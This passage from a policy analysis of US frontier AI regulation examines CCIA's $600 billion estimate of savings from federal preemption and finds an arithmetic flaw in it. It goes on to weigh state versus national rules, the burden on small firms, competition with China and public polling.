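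There is little evidence yet of how liability affects frontier developers, because the main cases against them are pending. Liability probably works better for repeated, provable harms than for a single disaster, after which compensation may be impossible.

### The $600 billion estimate

How these options compare depends on whether Congress or the states write the rules. CCIA estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, which is the most prominent figure for the cost of state regulation. CFO Dive notes that the group lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which would benefit from fewer state rules.

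The smaller part of the estimate concerns government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would raise AI use by 20%:

$1.3 trillion × 15% × 20% = $39 billion

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and converts it to about $660 billion a year. The government normally collects about 17.3% of output in taxes, so it would gain about $114 billion in 2035 and less in earlier years.

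CCIA wrongly credits preemption with the entire economic gain that Penn Wharton estimated for AI itself. This assumes that AI would add nothing to output while state laws remained in force. It also contradicts the contract calculation, where preemption raises AI use by only a fifth. If preemption added a fifth to the tax gain as well, that increase would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.

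Even the lower figure depends on a guess about how much state laws discourage AI use, and it leaves out any harm those laws prevent. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has published a separate estimate of up to $269 billion for the same policy. The calculation is even less relevant to frontier rules, because only three states have adopted laws on frontier models, while CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

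### One national rule or several state ones?

The case for a national rule does not depend on the $600 billion figure. A model is the same product in every state, and one large state's rule can affect what people elsewhere receive. State laws can also contradict each other. Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the information they need to do it. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asked Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws while it developed a national framework.

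Critics reply that the alternative to state law may be almost no law. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* makes this argument, and events since have supported it. Three states enacted frontier laws before either chamber of Congress had voted on the FRONTIER Act, which borrows much of their wording. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because Congress can learn from what they try.

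The states have so far been imperfect laboratories for AI regulation. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, which keeps compliance costs low but tests few alternatives. California keeps incident reports confidential, so other states may struggle to learn whether the system works. The Illinois audits will be a more useful experiment if Congress lets them begin.

Congress could also choose a middle option, such as the federal minimum standards, preemption with conditions, and waivers that Hung (2026) discusses. Federal car emissions law already lets California apply for a waiver to set stricter standards, which other states can then adopt. For frontier AI, a waiver could preserve a stricter audit requirement while preventing states from imposing incompatible ones.

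### Small firms and competition with China

Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that large developers can afford lawyers to handle many sets of state rules but start-ups cannot. It suggests that people should therefore be suspicious of Anthropic's support for regulation.

This objection is stronger for general AI laws than for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's proposal also has a high threshold, which Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports as $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. A start-up could still suffer indirectly if a developer passed on its costs or delayed a model the start-up needed.

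Trump has argued that a single federal standard would keep America ahead of China. The New York State Senate article argues that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up anyway. But China might have advanced faster without that regulation, so its progress does not prove that regulation is harmless. The effect of regulation probably depends on the rule. Publishing a safety report takes little time from research, while a long wait before each release could use up much of a lead measured in months. Unsafe development could also hurt America's position if thieves stole a model or an accident led to much harsher rules.

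### What the public wants

Americans generally favour AI safety rules, but the best-known national surveys did not cover the choices now before Congress. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question included slower progress as a drawback but not higher prices or competition with China, either of which might have changed some answers.

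In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 58% of people worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. People who answered "not far enough" could still prefer federal rules to state ones. Both surveys came before the Mythos release and the Hugging Face attack.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a survey finding that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. His wording assumes that the laws conflict and that costs are rising. The finding also does not show how many of those businesses would give up the laws' protections to avoid the costs. Fiefia said in December that the public seemed to strongly support mandatory audits, but Keith's report of the panel mentions no poll to support this.
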